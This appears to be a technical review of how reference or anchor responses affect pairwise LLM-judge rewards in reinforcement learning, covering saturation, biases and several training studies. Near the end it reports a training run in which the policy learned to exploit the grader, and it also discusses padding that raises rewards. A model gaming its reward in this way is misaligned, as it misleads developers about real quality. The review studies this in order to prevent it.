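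The choice of anchor affected the results about as much as the choice of grader. When the graders compared all pairs, their correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a difference of 0.181. For a given grader, the difference between the best and worst anchors was between 0.181 and 0.305. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the anchor, because there were 22 anchors and only five graders, and the best and worst of a larger set tend to be further apart. The exact differences are also uncertain, because the paper's summary and detailed tables give different values for some of these correlations.

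A single anchor picked at random gave an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. With more anchors, the average correlation rose and the results varied less, but the gain was smaller than the 0.10 lost by using o3 instead of a random model as the anchor. Developers often choose the strongest model because it looks like a natural standard.

A small pilot is enough to find a bad anchor. With ten prompts and at least three models, the estimated informativeness of the 22 anchors correlated at 0.86 or more with the full-dataset values, and the least informative anchors always ranked in the bottom three.

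The study assumes that preferences averaged over hundreds of prompts are roughly transitive. However, Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk had shown in 2025 that circular judgements also make rankings depend on the baseline.

### What carries over to training

A reference that is too strong or too weak saturates comparisons within a training group just as it does on a leaderboard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that mediocrity is relative to the models being compared, so the best anchor for a group of strong models is itself strong. In training, the best reference is therefore near the policy's current level on each prompt, which may be far above or below the middle of any leaderboard. Developers can also run a pilot before training by sampling a few responses per prompt, comparing them with the candidate references and rejecting any that nearly always win or lose.

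The correlations themselves don't carry over to training. The 22 models differ widely in ability, while the samples in a training group come from one policy and are usually much closer in quality. A reference that separates Gemma from o3 may not separate two drafts by the same model, and when the drafts are nearly equal, a difference between their verdicts is mostly noise. A leaderboard also averages over 750 prompts, whereas training uses each group's rewards immediately. A benchmark only has to rank the models correctly, but training also depends on the size of the rewards.

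The problem is easier in training because a trainer can choose a different reference for every prompt and change it during the run. A leaderboard anchor is a single model that everyone has to use, and it is strong on some prompts and weak on others.

### Reference strength in a training run

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested reference strength directly. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already fine-tuned for writing, to produce long texts. Qwen-Plus graded each output against a reference, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In separate runs, the fixed references came from the starting policy, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-R1, or a combined set of the best references. They scored the trained models on the WritingBench benchmark.

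| Source of the fixed references | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Starting policy | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best references | 82.51 |

In this experiment, references that were too strong did far more damage than references that became too weak. Training against the best references left the model worse than it was before training. The paper attributes this to wins being too rare early on, which destabilised learning. When the references came from the starting policy, the policy soon beat them easily and stopped improving. Its final score was still only 0.18 lower than with Qwen-Plus, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations of similar models.

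Two features of the setup made the strong references even harder to beat. The researchers chose training prompts with the largest quality gap between the best available response and the policy's own. They always showed the sampled response second, expecting position bias to work against it, which in effect strengthens every reference. With ordinary prompts and a balanced order, the best references might have done less harm. The table appears to report one training run per setting, so the small differences among the top three scores mean little.

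### Moving the reference with the policy

Lei and colleagues also tried using stronger references as training progressed. Before the run, they collected responses to each prompt from the starting policy and four stronger models, and sorted them by quality. Each prompt started with its weakest reference and moved to the next one up only when the policy's response beat the current one. Each prompt therefore advanced at its own pace, without extra sampling.

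This schedule averaged 84.49 across three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.83 for a static division into easier and harder material, 83.41 for no schedule and 82.17 for no reinforcement learning. The gain of about 1.1 points over no schedule is probably real but modest, given reported standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.5. The version with GRPO scored 84.51.

The promotion rule is crude because a single win moves a prompt up to a stronger reference and nothing moves it down again. A policy that beats a reference only 20% of the time will get past it after five attempts on average, and may then be compared with one it almost never beats. The rule works better if each prompt comes up only a few times in a run. A rule based on the win rate within a group, such as promoting above 80% and demoting below 20%, would more reliably keep the policy in the useful range, but Lei and colleagues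 did not test one.

*RankBuffer* (2026) extends this idea by keeping an ordered set of references for each prompt. The grader reads the whole set and places each sampled response between two references, or above or below them all. If several responses land in the same interval, the grader ranks them against each other. The rewards follow the final order and are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so all eight responses get different rewards even if they all beat the best reference. During training, the method adds to the set the best response above the top reference, adds a new reference to crowded intervals, and drops references that no longer have any responses near them.

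The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for four epochs. The initial references came either from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses, or from the policy itself. For each source, one run kept updating the references and another froze them after the first epoch. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Initial references | Updated throughout | Frozen after first epoch |
|---|---|---|
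| Nectar | 57.27 | 55.01 |
| Policy's own responses | 55.34 | 56.54 |

Updating the references helped when they came from outside the policy but hurt when they were the policy's own responses. The paper suggests that early responses from the policy can serve well as a fixed standard, but the results may be noisy. Starting with two, four or seven of the policy's own responses gave scores of 55.72, 55.34 and 57.24, which show no steady trend and vary nearly as much as the scores changed with updating. The model that graded the training responses also graded all four benchmarks, so some of the gains may be specific to how it grades.

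Two other results from *RankBuffer* are more informative about saturation. First, the policy clearly surpassed the Nectar references. After the first epoch, 71% of the references in the top tenth of the quality scale were responses the policy had written that had beaten everything in the set; after the fourth, 82% were. Second, when the researchers skipped the ranking within intervals, so that responses in the same interval tied and received equal rewards, the average score fell from 57.27 to 54.34.

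### The case for keeping references fixed

Wang and colleagues prefer references from a frozen policy because the same response can earn different rewards at different stages of training if the reference changes with the policy. PPO's value model then has to keep adjusting to the changing rewards, but in GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes most of the change in level. Under either algorithm, a changing reference prevents the reward from measuring progress, since a policy compared with its own latest output wins about half the time however good it becomes.

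The experiments don't settle the question. The baseline used the current policy's greedy output as its reference, and it did worse than training with frozen references. But it also used one reference instead of several and token probabilities instead of counted wins, and either difference could account for the gap.

A set of fixed references with different strengths avoids both problems. Suppose a prompt has three references, with scores of 0, 2 and 4, and a response's reward is the number it beats. As the policy improves from 0 to 4, it is never more than 1 point from the nearest reference, so its win rate against that reference stays between 27% and 73%. The chance that eight responses get identical verdicts from that reference never exceeds about 8%. The standard stays the same throughout, and there is no need for a rule about when to promote a prompt. However, this method requires three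 times as many comparisons, and some of them are always nearly useless because the policy wins or loses almost every time. The references must also differ in strength. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from a single frozen policy and found that performance levelled off or dipped slightly at 256 references, perhaps because so many responses from one source add little variety.

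## When the reference changes how the grader judges

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reference response contributes only its score. But the grader reads the full reference alongside the response it is judging, so the reference can have a context effect, changing which qualities the grader notices and how much they count. A glaring factual error in the reference may lead the grader to check the facts in both texts, while a dull reference may make style stand out.

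A context effect can lead a grader to rank the same two responses in opposite orders when it compares them with different references of equal strength, whereas saturation hides the difference between the responses. In the leaderboard study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, context effects may account for some of the variation between anchors that informativeness left unexplained, but the study didn't separate them from other causes.

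Context effects are only one possible cause of intransitive judgements. A grader that always checks the same three criteria and prefers whichever response wins on at least two can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A context effect can also change which of two responses earns the higher reward without making the judgements intransitive.

### Order and length

Adding two common biases to the Bradley-Terry model shows which of them depend on the reference:

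log-odds that y beats a = s(y) − s(a) + b + c·(length of y − length of a)

Here b is the order bias, positive when y is in the position the grader favours and negative otherwise, and c is the value of extra length, in points per 100 words.

With a fixed display order, the position bias b only shifts the reference's score. If the training code draws the order separately for each response, b becomes noise, equal to +0.4 or −0.4 when the grader favours one position 60 to 40. A response that is 0.5 points worse than another then gets the higher reward whenever it has the favoured position and the other doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, this noise makes up 39% of the variance in the log-odds. The errors largely average out over many groups, so they slow training more than they misdirect it. Judging each pair in both orders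 and averaging the log-odds removes b.

A developer can't remove the incentive to pad responses by picking a longer or shorter reference. The reference's length is the same for the whole group, so with log-odds rewards it disappears along with s(a) when the trainer subtracts the group mean, but the length of y remains. If c is 0.5, 200 words of padding raise the reward as much as a full point of quality, whatever the reference. When the reward is a win probability, a longer reference acts like a stronger one and changes the size of every reward difference, but 200 words are still worth one point. Removing the incentive takes a less biased grader or a separate length penalty, such as the one Reflection AI uses.

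With a fixed order, this is still a Bradley-Terry model, with the score s(y) + c·(length of y) instead of s(y). The score wrongly includes length, but a response's score is the same against every reference. This no longer holds if the formula contains a term that depends on y and a together, because such a term doesn't cancel.

### An error that makes accuracy count

Suppose a prompt asks for a short introduction to the Eiffel Tower. The policy writes a plain response with every fact right and a lively one with the wrong height. Reference E is reasonably well written but gives 1789 as the opening year, a century too early. Reference D is accurate but dull, and doesn't mention the height. When the grader compares each response with E, the wrong year prompts it to check facts, and it finds the wrong height too. D has no error to prompt that check, so a grader using D judges the responses on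 style.

For example, suppose the log-odds are a weighted sum of the differences in accuracy and style, with weights that depend on the reference. The plain response scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for style, and the lively one scores 1 and 2. Reference E scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for style, and reference D scores 2 and 0.

| Reference | Weight of accuracy | Weight of style | Plain response wins | Lively response wins |
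|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (wrong year) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 94% | 85% |
| D (accurate but dull) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 50% | 94% |

Training against E favours the plain response, while training against D favours the lively one with the mistake. Log-odds rewards and GRPO's normalisation can't fix this, because they keep whatever order the comparisons produce. The result also depends on the details of the pair. If D had included the correct height, the grader might have noticed the disagreement and caught the error.

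Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose a model of this kind for human choices. In each comparison, only the features on which the two items differ most enter the Bradley-Terry formula. They motivate the model with data from people judging which of two legislative districts is more compact. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons and B beat C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. If each district had a single score, A would be expected to beat C at least as often as it beat B. In their model, people can share one true ranking based on all the features and still make choices that contradict it.

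If a grader counted only the largest difference between a response and the reference, a badly flawed reference could also remove the reward for other qualities. For example, if two responses are both 3 points more accurate than the reference, and their styles are 1 and 2 points better, both win 95% of the time and the better style earns no extra reward. Against a reference with the same style but accuracy equal to theirs, they win 73% and 88% of the time.

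Some evidence suggests that language models' judgments of an option depend on the other options they see. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response and repeated the ranking. The two unchanged responses switched order in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced response came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. Some of these pairs were probably so close that any change to the prompt would have reversed them. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a technique from consumer research, adding a decoy candidate who was worse than one of the others in every respect. The decoy often made the models more likely to choose that other candidate, though the effect varied with the decoy's qualifications and was absent in one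 early test with GPT-4.

Neither result transfers directly to training, where the grader sees one sampled response and one reference at a time. A developer could test for context effects by grading the same group of responses several times against each of two similarly strong references. If the rankings differ more between references than between repetitions with the same reference, the reference is changing the judgement.

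### Scoring alone and choosing between two

Most experiments have tested only whether a grader judges differently when it sees two responses instead of one. A difference would show that the second response affects the judgement, but not that the effect depends on which reference is used.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on two sets of human-labelled pairs. The first contained 319 adversarial pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. The second contained 1,131 judgements of ordinary responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts. The table gives the percentage of human labels that each grader matched.

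| Grader | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, side by side | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

Graders did worse on the adversarial pairs when they saw both responses, and better on the ordinary ones. All these graders are now old, and the strongest of them did only 2 points worse on the adversarial pairs. The advantage of seeing both responses on MT-Bench may partly come from ties, since a grader that gives two responses the same whole-number score can't match a human who preferred one.

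Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts. In 64 of them, the grader correctly described the flaw in the worse response but chose it anyway. Their remedy has the grader analyse each response alone, then choose between the two with both analyses in view. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, while asking for separate analyses with both responses visible raised it only to 69%. For a group of responses that share one reference, the remedy would add one grader call per response and one for the reference, whose analysis can be reused.

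Tripathi and colleagues measured how often a change in style reverses a grader's preference. They took pairs from MT-Bench, recorded which response the grader preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten response overtook the other in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when the grader scored the responses separately. Results were similar across the four graders, which came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Some of these reversals may come from rewording in general, and testing neutral paraphrases would help to measure how many.

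A second test used pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well and asked the grader to judge only how well they followed them, so the correct verdict was a tie. The grader gave ties in 85% to 93% of cases when it scored the responses separately, but in only 2% to 7% when it compared them side by side. However, separate scores are less affected by style partly because they are coarse, which also makes them miss small improvements.

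### Tests from 2026

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the average scores GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave to competing responses differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was significant. When asked to choose between the responses, the same models still picked winners, but on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed from one repetition to the next. This inconsistency is more noise than bias, but the two are indistinguishable within a training group.

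*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tests graders of recorded speech, including Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. In side-by-side comparisons, the graders consistently preferred speech with richer content, choosing it 57% to 85% of the time, but their separate scores showed no consistent preference for it. Comparison may have created this preference or only made it measurable. The preference may not be a bias, since rich content, unlike loudness, may be a real merit.

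For text, the length term c now seems to vary from grader to grader. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in MT-Bench comparisons for 21 graders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found values below 0.011 for all of them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which the longer response added only filler. On its scale, where positive values mean a preference for the longer text, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the longer response was more complete, all five graders tested preferred it in at least 88% of cases. The two studies measure bias differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The filler test is more relevant to training, because a policy will learn to produce padding that ordinary responses don't contain if padding raises its reward.

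The large gaps of 2024 and 2025 may have narrowed with current text graders, as they had begun to do with GPT-4o. These two studies don't establish that, because neither compares side-by-side judgements with separate scores.

### Criteria made from the pair

One recent design deliberately makes the standard depend on the reference. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, a follow-up to *Writing-Zero*, have an ordinary language model write new criteria for every pair it compares. The grader first notes red lines for the prompt, such as facts that a response must get right. It then lists the one to five most decisive differences between the two responses and turns them into weighted criteria, drawing on a general guideline about quality. On each criterion it gives a verdict v from −2 to 2, and a program combines the verdicts using the weights w:

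reward = Σ w·v / Σ w

Changing the reference changes the criteria, because the new reference differs from the response in new ways. If only one of the two responses crosses a red line, the verdict on that criterion is +100 or −100. In training, the program adds points for requirements it can check itself, such as word limits.

The design addresses a failure that Jeong and colleagues found, in which a grader describes a flaw and then ignores it. Once the flaw is a criterion with a weight, the program counts it. The red lines also help in the Eiffel Tower example. If the grader finds both errors, the plain response scores 100 points higher than the lively one on the accuracy criterion, whichever reference is used. However, the grader still has to find the wrong height when D doesn't mention it.

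On two benchmarks, the grader agreed with human preferences more often when it wrote its criteria after seeing both responses than when it saw only the prompt. With Qwen3-235B as the grader, the full system, which also lists the differences between the responses, chose the preferred response in 90.7% of cases on RewardBench v2 and 82.3% on a set of Chinese user votes. Without the list of differences, the figures were 88.9% and 80.6%. When the grader wrote its criteria from the prompt alone, they were 86.2% and 75.5%.

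These benchmarks test only whether the grader can tell which of two responses is better, but training also compares the rewards of different responses. Suppose one response matches the reference except for a much better title. The title is then the only criterion, so a verdict of 2 gives a reward of 2. A second response fixes the reference's muddled structure (verdict 2, weight 3) but has a slightly worse title (verdict −1, weight 1), so its reward is (6 − 1)/4, or 1.25. The response with the better title gets the higher reward because dividing by the total weight discards how much the differences matter. If the grader used both criteria for both responses, the rewards would be 0.5 and 1.25, which is the right order. With either set of criteria, both responses correctly beat the reference, so a benchmark of pairs wouldn't detect the problem.

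The grader may also form a preference as soon as it sees both texts and then write criteria to justify it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that listing differences first reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. Changing the list of criteria may also add noise. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models that scored single responses with fixed rubrics. Changing only the order of the score options changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a prompt listed several criteria, their order also affected the scores. For the models that benefited from averaging over random orders of the score options, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

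The system has also supplied rewards for a full training run, with a random member of each group as the reference. The trained model averaged 71.3 across five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when a version of the system scored responses one at a time and 68.4 when a scalar reward model supplied the rewards. About half of the gain over one-at-a-time scoring came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. All three runs started from the same model. None combined comparisons with criteria fixed for each prompt, so the results don't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

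During that run, the grader judged every pair in both orders and recorded "Same" if its verdicts conflicted. The share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70, compared with 6% to 21% on the benchmarks. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the similarity of responses from the same policy. In the extended model, the grader's verdicts conflict when its order bias is larger than the difference in quality between the responses, so conflicts become more common as that difference shrinks.

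To keep the standard constant, a developer could have the grader write the criteria once per prompt and apply them to every comparison in the group. On the two benchmarks, agreement with people fell by 4.5 and 6.8 points when the grader wrote the criteria from the prompt alone. Agreement might fall less if the grader wrote them after reading the reference but before seeing any sampled response. The criteria would still depend on the reference, but they would be the same for every response in the group.

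## Training runs that use fixed references

Several developers now train against references prepared in advance and kept for the whole run. Most introduced the references together with a new grader or a new form of reward, so the improvement in the final model can't be credited to the references alone. The clearest evidence comes from a ByteDance team that trained the same policy with eight sets of references and changed only how it picked the references.

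### Picking references from the policy's own samples

For each prompt, Xu and colleagues sampled n responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, which was also the starting point for reinforcement learning, and used the one that a scalar reward model scored highest as the reference. They call these references "ground truth", although no person wrote or checked them. Generating references this way costs far less than having people write them. It also means the grader compares texts from similar distributions, which the researchers expect to make its judgements more robust.

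They repeated the training with different values of n, and once with the lowest-scoring of five samples as the reference. The table's middle column shows the average share of the starting policy's responses that the reference would outrank if the scalar reward model ranked them perfectly.

| Reference | Responses it outranks | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 17% | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 50% | 39.2 |
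| Best of 5 | 83% | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 91% | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 94% | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 97% | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 98% | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 98% | 41.2 |

Better references gave a better model up to n = 30, but the scores span only 2.5 points. From the best of 5 upwards, neighbouring settings differ by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The table appears to report one run per setting, so the ranking of the top few settings is uncertain.

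Surprisingly, a single random sample did worse as the reference than the worst of five samples. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the single sample's less stable quality. It may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so the same win probability means different things on different prompts. The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. The percentile of a single sample within the policy's range has a standard deviation of 29 points, about twice that of either the worst or the best of five. But the worst of five did better in only three of the six categories tested (reasoning, mathematics and language) and worse in coding, knowledge and instruction following, so the overall difference may be due to chance.

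Strong references can help training, even though the best available references left the model worse than before in the experiment by Lei and colleagues. Those references could come from much stronger models, whereas the policy itself wrote the best of thirty samples. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of thirty then lies about 1 point above the average, and an average response beats it 27% of the time. If the policy improves by 2 points during training, its win rate rises to 73%, which is still in the useful range. Against the worst of five, the win rate would start at 64% and end at 93%.

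Xu and colleagues attribute the decline beyond n = 30 to the scalar reward model, whose highest scores are the least trustworthy. That is plausible, because a larger n gives more chances to pick a response that scores well only because of the model's errors. It is less likely that the reference becomes too strong, since going from 30 samples to 50 barely changes its percentile. The researchers also find that final performance falls as the references' measured quality or stability gets worse. However, picking from more samples improves both, so the eight runs can't separate their effects.

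### Letting the value model see the reference

PPO reinforces tokens according to how far the outcome exceeds the value model's prediction, so if the value model isn't given the reference, its errors carry over into the updates. Suppose the policy's typical response scores 1 on two similar prompts, while the reference scores 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The response wins 73% of the time on the first prompt and 27% on the second. A value model that can't distinguish the prompts does best by predicting 50% for both. The response then gets an advantage of +0.23 on the first prompt and −0.23 on the second, though it is no better or worse than the policy's usual output.

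If the value model misjudges how hard a prompt's reference is to beat, the error is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels over many samples. With few samples per prompt, it adds noise to each update. With a fixed reference, the value model could in principle learn how hard each prompt's reference is to beat, because the reference never changes, but it would have to be trained on each prompt often enough.

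Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds the reference to the value model's input. They worried that the value model would then evaluate the policy, which isn't given the reference, by what a better-informed policy could do. This worry seems overstated, because the value model learns from the policy's actual responses, and giving the value model the reference doesn't change those responses. The extra information only makes its predictions more accurate.

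The second remedy keeps the reference out of the value model's input and trains the value model on scores from a new scalar reward model, distilled from the pairwise grader. The distillation minimises

(P(y beats y*) − (r(y) − r(y*)))²

where r is the new model's score. This loss can't reach zero. When y and y* are identical, the win probability is 0.5 and the difference between their scores is 0. Fitting the log-odds of winning instead of the probability would have avoided the inconsistency.

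On a smaller model, showing the reference to the value model gave better results than the distilled alternative by 2.3 to 3.1 points in five of six categories, and worse results by 0.4 points in instruction following. The researchers attribute the alternative's weaker results to inaccuracy introduced by distillation, since a grader that reads two texts together can detect differences that are lost when a model scores them separately. The experiment tests showing the reference against this one alternative, so it doesn't measure how much harm comes from hiding the reference alone. That would require a run with a value model trained directly on the pairwise reward without seeing the reference.

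A 70-billion-parameter model trained with the reference visible scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO on a scalar reward. It did better on six of eight public benchmarks. The largest gain was 4 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was 1.5 points lower. The pairwise grader agreed with human labels on 69.5% of in-domain pairs, compared with 65.8% for the scalar grader, so part of the gain may come from more accurate judgements.

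Xu and colleagues attribute some of the gain to saturation, which they regard as a safeguard. When the policy already beats a reference easily, the reward barely changes, so exploiting the grader on that prompt adds little reward. But the sigmoid is equally flat when the policy loses badly to the reference, which suppresses learning on the prompts where the policy most needs to improve.

### Counting wins over several frozen responses

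Wang and colleagues use several references per prompt and ask the grader only to name the better response. Before training, a frozen reference policy writes n anchors, a₁ to a_n, for each prompt. The reward for a sampled response o is then

r(o) = α · Σₖ 1[o beats aₖ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and eight anchors, the reward rises from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. An in-group variant replaces the anchors with the other seven responses in the group.

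The researchers fine-tuned the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, using a group size of eight. They built the graders from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 40,500 labelled comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people also explain their preferences. The baseline used the same graders, but its reward was the token probability that the response beats the current policy's greedy output.

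The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. In all these runs, the policy reasoned before answering and the grader received only the answer. The last column shows results from repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

| Reward | Llama, 8B grader | Llama, 3B grader | Qwen, 3B grader |
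|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 30.5 | 27.8 |
| Token probability, one greedy reference | 35.8 | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 36.4 | 33.2 |
| Wins over eight frozen anchors | 39.4 | 35.8 | 34.5 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 37.8 | 35.6 |
| Wins over eight frozen anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 37.5 | 35.8 |

Counting wins beat the token-probability baseline in every column. The choice between frozen anchors and the policy's own group made much less difference. In the six comparisons without voting, which include runs where the policy didn't reason first, each variant led three times on AlpacaEval 2. With the benchmark's 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so a difference of 0.7 points is too small to show that either variant is better. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, anchors led in five of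 the six comparisons.

Wang and colleagues present voting as a way to reduce noise, but it also makes the win probability a steeper function of quality. Their algorithm takes eight votes and counts a 4–4 tie as a win for the sampled response. If the votes were independent, a response that wins a single vote 73% of the time would win overall 96% of the time, and a response as good as an anchor would beat it 64% of the time. A steeper function saturates sooner, so it matters more that the anchors vary in strength.

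### Cycles and equal steps in the in-group variant

When the grader compares every pair in a group, its verdicts can form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the version with voting, Wang and colleagues accept the most lopsided verdicts first and discard any later verdict that would complete a cycle, which produces a complete ranking. Each response's reward is α times the number of responses ranked below it. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the 3B grader and 1.9 points with the 8B grader.

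Wang and colleagues want the gap between two rewards to be proportional to the gap in quality, but a complete ranking can't do this. It always gives eight responses the rewards 0, 0.1, …, 0.7, so GRPO gives the best an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53. Suppose one response is excellent and the other seven are equally mediocre. The ranking still spreads the seven responses' advantages from −1.53 to +1.09, purely by luck. With fixed anchors, if the excellent response beats all eight anchors and each of the others beats four, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. In practice, the seven win counts would also vary by luck, but the excellent response would still stand out.

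### What accounts for the gain

The baseline differs from the anchor method in the form of its reward and in the number and source of its references. It also makes fewer grader calls.

The extra calls don't fully explain the new methods' higher scores. In a further test with the 3B grader, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline as many calls as the new methods and combined the judgements in two ways. A majority vote scored 32.8 and an average of the probabilities scored 30.1, compared with 35.8 for frozen anchors and 36.4 for the in-group variant. Averaging gives a finer reward than voting but scored lower, so coarse rewards don't seem to be the baseline's main problem either.

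The number of references is a more likely cause than the use of frozen references. The in-group variant, which takes its references from the current policy, did about as well as frozen references. The training code also randomly places the sampled response first or second in each comparison, so using several references averages out the position bias. With one reference, the random order can decide the reward. Replacing the eight frozen references with eight fresh samples from the current policy would directly test whether the source matters.

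Adding more frozen anchors raised performance, but eight or sixteen gave most of the benefit. Performance dipped slightly at 256 anchors, and the suggested cause is too little variety. That could explain a plateau but does little to explain a fall, because extra samples from the same policy only bring the share of wins closer to the true win rate against that policy.

The scaling factor α could explain the dip by changing how much a bonus for correct formatting matters. When the policy reasons first, the trainer adds 1 to the reward of every response that uses the required tags. GRPO cancels the scale of a reward used alone, so α should matter only relative to this bonus. With eight anchors and α = 0.1, beating every anchor adds 0.8, which is less than the bonus. With 256 anchors, beating all of them would add 25.6 if α stayed the same, and the bonus would hardly matter. This explanation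 fits the in-group variant, where performance held steady for α between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined beyond 1.

The reported training times are hard to reconcile with the number of comparisons. With groups of eight, the anchor method makes 64 comparisons per prompt and the in-group variant makes 28. Yet training took 10.6 hours with the anchor method and 13.2 hours with the in-group variant, compared with 10.5 hours for the baseline. Running the grader in parallel with the policy updates hides some of the grading time, but it doesn't explain why the method with more comparisons was faster. For planning a run, the comparison counts are a better guide than these times.

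### A large-scale run at Reflection AI

Reflection AI used fixed references to train a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The run was part of training an "alignment teacher", whose behaviour the developers later merged with that of a second teacher specialised in coding and other agentic work. The prompts were public general-knowledge and advice questions, cut to the user's first message, and each had one fixed reference.

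The developers controlled the difficulty by choosing which model wrote the references. If the references were too easy to beat, the rewards were already saturated when training began. With references from mid-sized models, the rewards were useful at the start but saturated by the end.

They also have evidence, from a wider set of tasks, that the spread of rewards within a group predicts how fast the reward rises:

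dR/dt = κη·σ_R

R is the average reward, σ_R its standard deviation within a group, and κη a learning constant. The constant was fitted on one run, and the equation was then used to predict the gain in each type of reward across 318 runs from measurements taken before training. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the highest reward that repeated sampling could reach. For win-or-loss verdicts, σ_R is 0.5 at a win rate of 50% and 0.22 at 95%, so the equation predicts that the reward rises less than half as fast against a reference the model beats 95% of the time as against one it beats half the time.

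Reference strength and the supervised training data both affected how the arena score improved during reinforcement learning. When the developers rewrote the reasoning in that data to be more concise and less formulaic, the starting model's arena score didn't change, but it then rose much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe.

The reward format also mattered. The grader's preference logits gave near-maximal rewards for tiny or non-existent differences in quality. Wang and colleagues found something similar in a grader that reasons about single responses, where 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Reflection AI adopted a five-level verdict with separate levels for slight and strong preferences, so it can express a small difference that a probability near 0 or 1 exaggerates.

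### Penalties that depend on the reference

Because the grader preferred longer responses, Reflection AI subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. When the reference is too weak, this penalty can become the only source of differences in reward. Suppose four responses all get the top verdict, worth 1, and the penalty is 0.05 per 100 words. Responses of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words then get rewards of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, which GRPO's normalisation turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The policy gets a full-strength update towards shorter responses and learns nothing about quality. A trainer that discards groups with equal rewards won't discard this one unless it checks the verdicts before subtracting the penalty.

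For two further penalties, the developers instead multiplied the preference reward by a factor from a grader. The model had begun to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation after training on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for details. The developers therefore added one grader to flag such unnecessary content and another to flag responses that held back an answer.

Strong references weaken a penalty for needless questions if it is applied as a multiplier. A factor of 0.5 cuts a reward of 1 to 0.5, but cuts 0.25 only to 0.125 and leaves 0 unchanged. If the reference is so strong that nearly every response loses clearly, needless questions barely lower the reward. A subtracted penalty stays the same size whatever the verdict.

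### The recipe that collapsed

The run succeeded on the third version of the recipe. Under the first, the arena score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the grader. The score levelled off early under the second version and kept improving under the third. The second version used both a stronger grader and stronger references, so the results don't show which change prevented the collapse. The stronger grader seems more likely, because the policy was exploiting the grader's errors and a better reference wouldn't have corrected them. For the third version, the developers blocked the tricks that the policy had learned.

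Even with fixed references, Reflection AI had to keep checking the grader against people, so every two weeks it collected new human judgements on the latest responses. Coverage had the most influence on overall preference for early, weaker versions of the model, but as the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Even with carefully chosen references, a grader calibrated on the early responses would have kept rewarding coverage after people cared less about it.

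### Practice at other developers

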